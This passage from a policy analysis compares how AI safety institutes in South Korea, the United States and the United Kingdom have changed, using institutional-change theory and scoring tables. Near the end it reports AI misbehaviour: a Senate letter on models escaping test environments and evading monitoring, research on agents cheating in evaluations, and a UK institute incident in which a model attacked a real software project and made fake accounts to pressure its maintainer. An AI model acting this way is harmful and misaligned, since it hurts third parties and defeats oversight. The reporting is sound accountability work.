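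On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that precedent, six to three. The majority held that Congress may not require cause for dismissing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. But the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that the Court ruled against the president in a companion case about the Federal Reserve.

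Before the decision, an analyst could have given an American agency a high score for appointments if its statute protected its leaders from dismissal. For most agencies that score should now be low, even if the clause remains in the statute. The Senate still has the power to confirm leaders, but this only affects who is appointed next. The decision does not directly affect the US center, because its leaders never had this protection.

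### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI safety institute opened before the law behind it passed, so the law moved an existing office up the ranking of legal forms. Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024) reported in May that the science minister planned to open the institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, an existing research body. It opened on 27 November, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024), and the National Assembly passed the law a month later.

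How far it moved depends on one verb in Article 12. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from an American technology think tank, summarises the article as establishing the institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, writes that the act called on the minister to "establish, designate, or operate" three bodies, including the institute. Neither summary makes clear whether the minister *may* or *shall* run an institute. "May" is more likely, and it would match Article 11, which ITIF says authorises the minister to designate an AI policy center. In July 2026, Lee described the creation of that center as still unaddressed, which suggests that permission alone can achieve little. Since the verb is uncertain, it makes sense to score the institute both ways.

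For illustration, each question below gets 0, 1 or 2 points. Higher scores mean more veto power in the first three rows and more discretion in the last four.

| Question | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whose consent is needed to close the institute? | 0 | With "may", the minister's alone; with "shall", 1 point, because the Assembly would have to change the law |
| Who controls money and appointments? | 0 | The institute sits under the ministry |
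| Do veto holders defend it? | 1 | Parties broadly supported the act, but not necessarily the institute |
| Does the mandate impose duties? | 1 | It lists tasks without fixing how much testing to do |
| Are there numerical triggers? | 2 | None for the institute's own work |
| Are the key terms narrow? | 2 | The purpose is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI |
| Are there deadlines? | 2 | None among the tasks that ITIF lists |

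The institute scores 1 out of 6 for veto power, or 2 if the verb is "shall", and 7 out of 8 for discretion. Veto power is weak and discretion high on either reading. These totals are only an illustration. Nobody has validated the questions, the points or the equal weights against real outcomes, and another reader could reasonably award different points. Adding the points also lets formal vetoes offset a lack of willing defenders.

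To delete Article 12, the Assembly would have to pass a bill, which the president could send back within fifteen days. In December 2024 the opposition controlled the Assembly, so rival parties held these two vetoes. Since the presidential election of June 2025, one party has held both. By Tsebelis's reasoning, the act became easier to change that summer, although its text stayed the same.

The point awarded for defenders is generous, because a party could remain loyal to the act and care little about the institute. Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, records overwhelming support from both main parties, despite the turmoil after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. But legislators were voting for a large package. Lee notes that lawmakers describe 80 to 90 per cent of the act as promotion of industry, and the duty in Article 37 to secure funding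 also concerns promoting the AI industry.

Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts conversion where veto power is weak and discretion is high. For the Korea AI Safety Institute, the obvious shift would be from examining dangerous models to helping domestic companies sell theirs. Its *Vision & Mission* already lists safety support for Korean AI companies as one of three goals, alongside scientific understanding and policy. Signs of conversion would be evaluators moving to consulting work, or help with product certification replacing tests for catastrophic risks, while Article 12 stayed the same. Hacker's earlier table would instead predict an open revision of the law or the end of the institute.

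ITIF has urged the Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute can evaluate AI systems already in use, monitor their failures and publish its findings. If the Assembly repeatedly fails to pass such an amendment while more systems cause trouble after release, that would be a sign of drift.

The Assembly amended the act before it took effect on 22 January 2026. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026) dates the vote to 30 December 2025, with some provisions taking effect alongside the act and the rest on 21 July 2026. Digital Today reported that the changes create demand for AI in the public sector, support start-ups and provide a basis for a separate AI research institute. The official contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) shows two new articles on research institutes in the industry chapter, and Article 12 is still headed "AI Safety Institute".

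Adding new research bodies alongside the safety institute is layering. They could eventually compete with it for scarce researchers and money, but there is no evidence yet that they have. The imbalance in attention is fairly clear in the National AI Strategy Committee's *Korea AI Action Plan* (2026), the government's plan for 2026 to 2028. Its twelve strategy areas include computing infrastructure, regulatory innovation and defence, but none has safety in its title.

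The government has also limited enforcement. Lee reports that, after complaints from industry, it will impose no fines for at least a year from when the act took effect. In a December 2025 survey, 98 per cent of 101 local AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. The ministry called its approach "minimum necessary regulation", according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. Even after the grace period, the maximum fine will be 30 million won (about $20,000), which would mean little to a large developer.

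The delay is better evidence about the ministry than about the institute. The ministry investigates companies and issues corrective orders. The institute never had those powers, so suspending fines does not weaken it. The institute's own description of its work shows no sign of conversion either. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists, among the risks to examine, models that could help produce chemical or biological weapons or get around human oversight. But a web page is weak evidence of what staff do, and budgets and published evaluations would be better.

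The predicted conversion had not visibly happened by December 2026. The clearest change was layering, which Mahoney and Thelen expect where veto power is strong and discretion is low, the opposite of the institute's scores. That counts somewhat against their table, but the layering affected the act as a whole, and the scores were only for the institute. A majority may also find it convenient to add rules even when it could replace them. The forecast was not blind either, because the amendment was already public when the scores were assigned. The suspension of fines can end in January 2027 at the earliest. Another extension would be evidence that the ministry is neglecting enforcement of the act. A shift in the institute's testing programme would bear directly on the prediction of conversion.

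## United States: the revoked executive order and the redirected AI center

South Korea has not yet had a government that wants to undo its institute. The United States got a government that wanted to undo President Biden's AI policy fifteen months after he set it in autumn 2023. When President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, he inherited Executive Order 14110, which placed specific duties on federal agencies and AI developers, and the AI Safety Institute, a small office with a loosely worded purpose. He revoked the order the same day. The institute still exists under its third name, but its work has changed.

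The same administration created the executive order and the AI center in the same week, without Congress, and both faced the same successor. Their texts differed mainly in how much room they left for interpretation, so comparing them is a reasonable way to examine whether discretion affects the kind of change an institution undergoes.

### Scoring both texts

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is 36 pages long and defines its terms in detail. A "dual-use foundation model", for example, is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and evading human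 control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department ninety days to start requiring developers of models that met this definition to report how they were training the models, how they protected them from theft and how the models performed in adversarial tests. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

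The institute's founding text was a November 2023 Commerce Department press release, which said the institute would support standards for testing advanced models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content and give researchers places to study emerging risks. No developer had to submit a model, and the institute had no deadline for testing one.

The following table shows the scores for 20 January 2025 on the seven questions from the South Korean case. As before, the first three rows measure veto power and the last four measure discretion.

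| Question | Order 14110's reporting duty | AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Whose consent is needed to end it? | 0: the president's alone | 0: the commerce secretary's alone |
| Who controls money and appointments? | 0: the president and his appointees | 0: the department, with a yearly budget |
| Do veto holders defend it? | 0: the president had campaigned against it | 0: no sign that the new leadership would |
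| Does the text impose duties? | 0: developers must report | 1: it lists tasks but fixes no amount of testing |
| Are there numerical triggers? | 1: yes, but the department could change them | 2: none |
| Are the key terms narrow? | 1: a long definition with open-ended examples | 2: "safety" and "risks" have no fixed limits |
| Are there deadlines? | 0: ninety days | 2: none |

The order and the institute both score 0 out of 6 for veto power. For discretion, the order scores 2 out of 8 and the institute 7. Like the South Korean scores, these were not blind, but the gap in discretion is wide enough that changing either score by a point or two would probably not change the prediction.

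Mahoney and Thelen would expect displacement for the order and conversion for the institute. Hacker's earlier table points to layering for the order and to formal revision, replacement or elimination for the institute.

### What Trump did with the order

Trump needed only one signature to revoke Order 14110 and dozens of his predecessor's other orders. Within days, he signed a second order directing his advisers on science, AI and national security to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies were then to suspend or rewrite any that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI.

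This is displacement because new policy goals replaced the old ones, but it comes close to plain removal because the old reporting duty ended without a replacement. Hacker's expectation of layering fails here because people add rules around an arrangement when they cannot get rid of it, and Trump could get rid of this one.

The institute stayed open after the order was revoked. The Commerce Department had set it up to support the order's duties, but through a separate decision, so closing it required another decision. The institute operated for a few months without the policy it was meant to serve before Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced his plans for it.

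### The June 2025 mission

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it six tasks. The table compares them with the 2023 announcement.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall role | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, especially for the most advanced models | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI |
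| Standards | Support standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content | Develop guidelines on security and help industry write voluntary standards |
| Testing | Provide settings in which researchers can evaluate emerging risks and address known harms | Lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security |
| Risks to examine | Not limited to a list | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
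| Rival countries' AI | No separate task | Assess its capabilities and adoption, and look for back doors and covert behaviour |
| Work abroad | Coordinate with similar institutes in allied countries | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and secure US dominance of standards |

Lutnick also left much of the center unchanged. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which confirmed this to its advisory committee that month and listed the change among its June announcements (NIST, 2025). The center could still make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and its list of dangers still included cyberattacks and biological weapons.

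Biden's order had named the evasion of human control as one of three examples of serious risk. Lutnick's statement omits it and mentions covert behaviour only in connection with rival countries' systems. Because the statement introduces its examples with "such as", the center is still free to study loss of control in American models, but a director who preferred not to could argue that it was not yet a "demonstrable" risk.

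People disagreed at the time about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, thought the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported both a stronger focus on the potential of commercial AI and continued work on safety and vulnerabilities.

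Carvao's reading fits the text better. The 2023 announcement contains nothing like the duty to oppose foreign regulation, which could put the center at odds with the institutes it used to coordinate with. MacKenzie was right that much of the testing would continue, as the center's later publications show.

### Conversion by press release

The result looks like the conversion that Mahoney and Thelen would expect. The same office, under the same parent agency and with similar testing agreements, was now working towards a different purpose. Strictly, though, conversion leaves the rules as they are, and Lutnick wrote a new announcement instead of reinterpreting the word "safety" in the founding one.

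That counts as displacement of the mandate under their four questions, and it also fits Hacker's prediction of an open revision or replacement. The best description is probably that Lutnick converted the organisation by displacing its mission text, so each table fits about half of the case.

This weakens the argument from discretion. Discretion matters most when a text is hard to change, but Lutnick could replace the institute's founding press release as easily as Trump could revoke the order. He did not need the press release to be vague, and more precise wording would have given the institute little more protection.

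### Discretion or industry support?

Support from the companies it tested may have saved the institute, if discretion did not. The order required developers to report to the government, whereas the institute's tests were voluntary. Reich had noticed that this arrangement suited the companies. MacKenzie attributed the center's survival to support from industry groups, lawmakers of both parties and the public. His organisation had an interest in saying so, but the opening line of the center's new mission supports his explanation by describing the center as a service to industry.

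The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of a measure's wording from the effect of the burden it imposes. A precise duty tends to provoke opposition because it burdens someone, and a vague offer of help rarely does. Separating the two effects would require a precise rule that companies liked or a vague body that they resented, and this pair includes neither.

The order's fate also has a simpler political explanation. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal the order but did not mention the institute. Trump revoked the whole document, including parts that hardly any company minded, such as its plans to attract AI specialists into government. That looks more like keeping a promise than judging particular duties. The review that followed was more selective and let officials keep what they found useful.

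Industry support seems the better explanation for the institute's survival, though discretion may help explain why its redirection caused so little trouble. MacKenzie's welcome fits Mahoney and Thelen's expectation that supporters will be tolerant when nobody attacks an institution outright. The new mission was broad enough for supporters of the old institute to recognise it, which gave the people most likely to object a reason not to.

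The limits of this kind of support became clear the following year. Companies could make it awkward to close the center, but they had no say in who ran it or what it published.

### A center without a settled director

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, to direct the center, but the White House had him removed four days into the job, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The article attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the episode as a change of plan and corrects an earlier statement that Burns would leave the center altogether.

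Chris Fall was leading the center by the summer. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that Burns's replacement resigned after a few months and that the center has had no permanent leader since. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director.

The center's access to companies grew during the same period. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements to have their models tested. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the center since the Biden years, so it now had arrangements with most of the leading American developers. Transformer notes that the Commerce Department removed its description of the new agreements from its website later that month without giving a reason.

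The center's access to AI models did not give it influence over the administration's decisions about them. In early summer the administration restricted Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable through export controls, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the restricted model could do, and his staff appear to have tested it days before it went offline. But according to Transformer, the decisions resulted from a contest among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff. No law required any of them to consult the center.

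### The 2026 order and the halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that assigned much of the testing of advanced models to other agencies. It gave the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency sixty days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and that the director of NIST is only one of several officials to consult. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it significant that an intelligence agency was chosen to lead the evaluation of commercial AI. Developers take part voluntarily, and can give the government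 access to a model up to thirty days before its wider release.

A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had directed the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The center would keep testing models for the government. The instruction came amid worry that models such as Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

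OpenAI had called for a stronger center the week before. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, then asked the White House to let the center publish again. In his letter of 30 June, he praised the NSA's expertise but argued that public findings help the whole research community (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He particularly credited the center's work on security flaws in Chinese models. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

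The center was still publishing some research, so the Associated Press's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British institute, followed six days later and covered a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company. NIST's online publication list also includes an entry for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August, and a guide to handling incidents during training and evaluation that carries the center's newest name.

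The list has a gap in reports about American models. While it was still the AI Safety Institute, the office and its British counterpart published joint pre-release tests of two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. An earlier copy of NIST's list includes both tests. Since Lutnick changed the mission, every entry that names a model under evaluation concerns a Chinese one. The first was NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

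Public testing had therefore turned towards foreign rivals well before the halt of June 2026. This shift followed directly from the 2025 mission, which included separate tasks on rival countries' AI. The halt may have prevented new reports on American models, but there had been few signs that any were coming.

The studies of Chinese models are still serious technical work. In the Kimi K3 study, evaluators had the model attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The GLM-5.2 assessment found that the model may resist hijacking attempts better than other open-weight Chinese models, a favourable result that an office producing only propaganda would probably have left out.

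The Kimi K3 study also provides indirect evidence about access. The evaluators ran the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Outsiders normally need the developer's help to do this, so at least one of the two institutes still had close access to leading American models after the halt. The published comparison gives averages, which reveal little about any single model.

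### Money

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a government technology fund that is spread over two years.

A regular allocation is an improvement on the spare funds that Reich's colleagues had relied on, but it does not seem to have grown. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a software vendor's blog post and therefore a weak source, reports that the $10 million matches the levels for 2024 and 2025. Over those years the number of developers with testing agreements rose from two to at least five, and their models became far more capable. In June 2026, members of the House of Representatives tried to authorise much more money through a bill that would also establish the center in law, but a $20 million spending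 ceiling stopped them.

### From AI to "super intelligence"

The center's third name came from a government-wide change in terminology. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the order as an instruction to use "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch. NIST's main page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and was last changed on 30 September. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

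Unlike the 2025 renaming, which came with a new purpose, the 2026 renaming changed little besides the name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that references to one of NIST's laboratories have become references to "NIST staff". Although researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human ability, the listed tasks do not indicate a change of subject.

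The edits to the text left its list of risks unchanged. By then, loss of control had become a current concern. On 13 October the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to the White House that companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* lists their requests, including enough money and expertise for the center to keep up and the capacity to test models independently.

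The center's staff have used the discretion in their mandate to work on some of these topics anyway. Its website has a research post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, and the incident guide covers problems during training and testing. Discretion seems to have worked against drift here, although Mahoney and Thelen associate high discretion with drift. A closed list of risks would have gone out of date, but the phrase "such as" let the staff respond without waiting for a new text.

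### The move towards the White House

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Eight days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

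A White House official gave coordination as the reason, saying that dealings with the Commerce Department had gone so badly that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. The events of the summer make this plausible, since the government restricted a model with little regard for the center's test results. But the official spoke anonymously, and the White House would probably give the same reason if its aim were control.

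Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the administration would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could give the center more prominence, and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but pointed to the new Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

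Both views could be right, because an adviser near the president can gain influence while losing independence. The critics' case is somewhat stronger because one safeguard disappeared on 19 August, when the Commerce Department issued a new policy on scientific integrity. A letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) objects that the policy drops earlier commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data. A letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) names NIST among the agencies whose work is now more exposed. Both letters mainly concern the census and economic statistics, and neither gives an example of interference with the center's findings.

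### Sorting the events

Mahoney and Thelen's categories fit some of these events much better than others.

| Event | Kind of change | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Order 14110, January 2025 | Displacement | Trump removed the old duties and set a different policy |
| New mission, June 2025 | Conversion of the organisation, through displacement of its text | The office and much of its work stayed; its purpose changed |
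| Classified testing led by the NSA, June 2026 | Layering | A new process took over work beside an unchanged mission |
| Halt in public reports, June 2026 | Conversion | Officials used the mission's silence on publication |
| Flat funding | Drift through neglect | The workload grew and the allocation did not |
| No permanent director | Neither so far | A vacancy is neglect, but no rule has lost its effect |
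| Burns's removal; the name CAISSI | Neither | The rules and the purpose stayed the same |
| Reporting to the White House | Conversion, if it lasts | The mission still places the center's work within NIST |

The halt in publication is the clearest case of conversion in the strict sense, clearer than the famous change of 2025. Nobody edited the mission. It calls for "unclassified evaluations" but does not require the center to publish them, and officials deliberately took advantage of that omission, which rules out drift. The halt reduced the center's output, but it also changed the center's purpose. An office that tests American models only for other officials, while publishing on Chinese ones, has a different audience and function from the one that Biden's Commerce Department announced.

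Layering is hard to explain here, because the center had neither the strong defenders nor the precise rules that Mahoney and Thelen associate with layering. Trump could have rewritten the center's mission or handed its staff to the NSA, but he built a second process next to it. South Korea's legislators also added to what existed when they could have replaced it. Perhaps officials who want to control the work themselves find a new body attractive, however well protected the old one is. By the Journal's account, the June order was a victory for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, so it may have had more to do with rivalry inside the administration than with opposition to testing.

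Flat funding counts as drift only under the looser definition, which does not require anyone to deliberately keep the rules unchanged. The House spending ceiling blocked an increase, but it applied to agencies in general, and there is no evidence that anyone set it to weaken the center. Inadvertent neglect seems more likely, though the effect on staff is much the same.

Erosion is harder to judge than the kind of change. The center has more testing agreements than it had under Biden, and Transformer's two sources said in July that its testing and research were continuing as before. Its technical staff still included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI. But the Associated Press mentions departures without counting them, the director's post is empty, and there are no public results on American models. On balance, the center has kept most of its ability to examine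 models but lost much of its ability to tell anyone outside government what it finds. A published evaluation of a named American model, with unfavourable results left in, would be good evidence that this loss is not permanent.

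## United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes unfavourable findings about named American models. In October 2026 it described how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during one of its own tests. But the institute's legal protection is about as weak as the US center's, and its mandate is about as loose. It also lost the word "safety" from its name in February 2025, four months before the US center did.

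### Scoring the founding documents

The institute's closest equivalent to a founding act is a command paper, a policy document that ministers present to Parliament without needing a vote. In its overview of the paper, the UK government gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". Almost any research on advanced AI could serve that purpose.

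The government set up the institute without a duty to promote AI. The taskforce it grew out of had also looked for uses of AI in public services and tried to strengthen British AI capabilities. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reports that those two jobs stayed with the science department, while safety research and testing went to the institute.

The table applies the same seven questions as before to the institute just before its renaming.

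| Question | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whose consent is needed to end it? | 0 | The government's alone |
| Who controls money and appointments? | 1 | Ministers, though they had pledged funding up to 2030 |
| Do veto holders defend it? | 1 | The Labour government had promised it a statute |
| Does the mandate impose duties? | 1 | It lists functions but fixes no amount of testing |
| Are there numerical triggers? | 2 | None |
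| Are the key terms narrow? | 2 | "Surprise" and "advanced AI" have no fixed limits |
| Are there deadlines? | 2 | None for testing a model |

The institute scores 2 out of 6 for veto power and 7 out of 8 for discretion, compared with 0 and 7 for the US center. Both of its points for veto power rest on promises that ministers could break, so its veto power is still weak. Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts conversion, and Hacker's predicts an open revision, replacement or closure. Like the earlier scores, these were not assigned blind.

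### Promises of legislation

By early December 2026 Parliament had passed no law establishing the institute or giving it powers, and the government had not introduced a bill to do so, though it had once intended to. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the Labour government agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation. It promised to consult on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing. The stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers. Such a statute would have made the institute harder to close, but would not necessarily have given it power over anyone.

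That promise came before the renaming. In July 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark answered a parliamentary question, titled "AI Security Institute", about whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. She replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

Pressure for legislation grew in 2026. In a House of Lords debate in June, a speaker called for statutory principles on AI and for companies to appoint officers responsible for it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). After a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Neither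 statement committed him to a bill.

The nearest thing to one was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government would explore using the bill and the wider regime to protect those services from AI systems that evade human oversight. The government would also look at how organisations could report near misses. The plans do not mention giving the institute the power to demand access to models.

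In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing a few weeks later. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that frontier development happens mostly in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology if it acted alone.

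The institute has little protection, as became clear in July 2026 when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department it belonged to. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that AI policy and dealings with the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, presents the reorganisation as a way to build a stronger centre of government. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought the old department had made sense.

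The move brought the institute closer to power, but a prime minister who disliked the institute could have used the same authority to break it up. Parliament has little control over the institute. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### What ministers dropped and added

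Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. His department said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to a Commons committee chair that the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

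| Subject | Plan of 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | One of the harms to society to test for | No longer a focus |
| Crime | Help with cybercrime | Also fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new criminal misuse team |
| Weapons | Help with acquiring them | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Loss of human control | A subject for testing | Still among the risks that Kyle cited |
| Partners | Companies and other governments | Closer work with defence and security bodies as well |

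The criminal misuse team was to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, according to eWeek. The security partners included the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's laboratory.

Loss of control remained in ministers' plans. In a statement to Parliament recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle spoke of "the risks of tomorrow" and cited a warning in the *International AI Safety Report* about AI systems without people to direct them. He also said the institute would test open and closed models from any country.

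The mission statement has also changed, though less than the name. The AI Security Institute now aims to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and to develop and test ways of reducing those risks. The new mission no longer mentions humanity or the public interest, but it does not contain the word "security" either, and a future director could resume work on bias without amending it.

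### Two readings of the new name

Many observers thought the narrowing was real. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, as saying he was "deeply concerned". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* described the change as a significant shift in the AI Security Institute's mission, away from ethical questions and towards cyber threats.

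Kyle insisted that the work "won't change". Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reports both that assurance and his department's statement about bias, which are hard to reconcile if taken literally. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, gave a more consistent account, saying that its focus had been on security from the start.

Hogarth's account fits what the institute had published. Its two joint pre-release tests with the American institute in late 2024 examined biology, cyberattacks and software development. Bias was in the founding plan but was never as prominent as these subjects in the testing of new models. When ministers removed bias from the mandate, they therefore cut a fairly small part of the institute's work.

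No other body clearly took over the work removed from the institute. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* described discriminatory uses of AI, including profiling prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and ethnic minority people. Several regulators deal with some of these harms, but the committee found no single body coordinating AI regulation. An advisory institute could not have filled that gap alone, but its tests might have given the regulators evidence.

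A more favourable interpretation is that the new name protected the existing research. Kyle announced it three days after a summit in Paris at which the US vice president, JD Vance, had criticised excessive caution about AI, and Fortune found Kyle's remarks similar in tone. In that climate, an institute concerned with weapons and hackers was easier to defend than one associated with bias. The institute also needed to keep working with American companies and officials.

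The evidence for this is circumstantial. Labour had promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, so ministers were probably not about to close it. Protection from Washington's disapproval is more plausible, and cooperation with the US did continue. The two countries' institutes published their joint study of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the Cabinet Office mentioned work with the US government when it announced tests of the latest models that October.

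### Whether the research followed the name

If the institute had changed its research to match its new name, studies of crime and cyberattacks should have displaced studies of whether people can control AI. The institute does do plenty of cyber work. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about the institute's finding, published in May, that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were well above that trend.

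One of the institute's 2026 studies began as a cyber test but became research on alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. In July, evaluators gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without its usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

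Researchers then replayed the scenario and published their findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. This result makes it less likely that the model had mistaken the project for part of the exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret.

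After learning what the model could do, the institute investigated why the model had done it and published an account that embarrassed both itself and Anthropic. A body that cared only about attackers would not have needed to investigate the cause.

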